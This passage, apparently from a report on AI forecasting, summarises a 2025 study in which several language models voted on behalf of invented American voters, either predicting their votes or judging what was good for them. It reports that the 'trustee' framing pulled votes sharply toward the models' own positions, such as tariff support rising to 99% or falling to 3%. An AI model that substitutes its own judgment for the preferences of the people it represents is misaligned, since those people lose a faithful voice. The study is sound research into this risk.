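### Asking what is good for people

A forecast also depends on asking the model for a prediction instead of a judgement. Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested this with 100 fictional American voters whose biographies GPT-4o had written. As a "delegate", the model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As a "trustee", it rated how good a yes or no vote would be for that person in the short and long term, and the researchers counted the vote with the higher weighted total.

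When the trustee prompt put heavy weight on the long term, support for the ten contested policies in the study's main results moved by an average of 19 points with Claude Sonnet, 26 with Claude Haiku, 27 with GPT-4o and 32 with GPT-4o mini. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% on average across the four models. The shifts generally brought the votes closer to the positions the models took without a voter profile. On subjects where experts largely agree, such as cutting carbon emissions, the shifts usually brought the votes closer to the experts' view. But support for higher tariffs, which most economists oppose, rose from 63% to 99% with Claude Sonnet, while it fell from 64% to 3% with GPT-4o mini. The starting percentages are predictions about invented people, so the shifts measure how far the trustee prompt moves a model from the preferences it predicts, not from those real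 Americans state.
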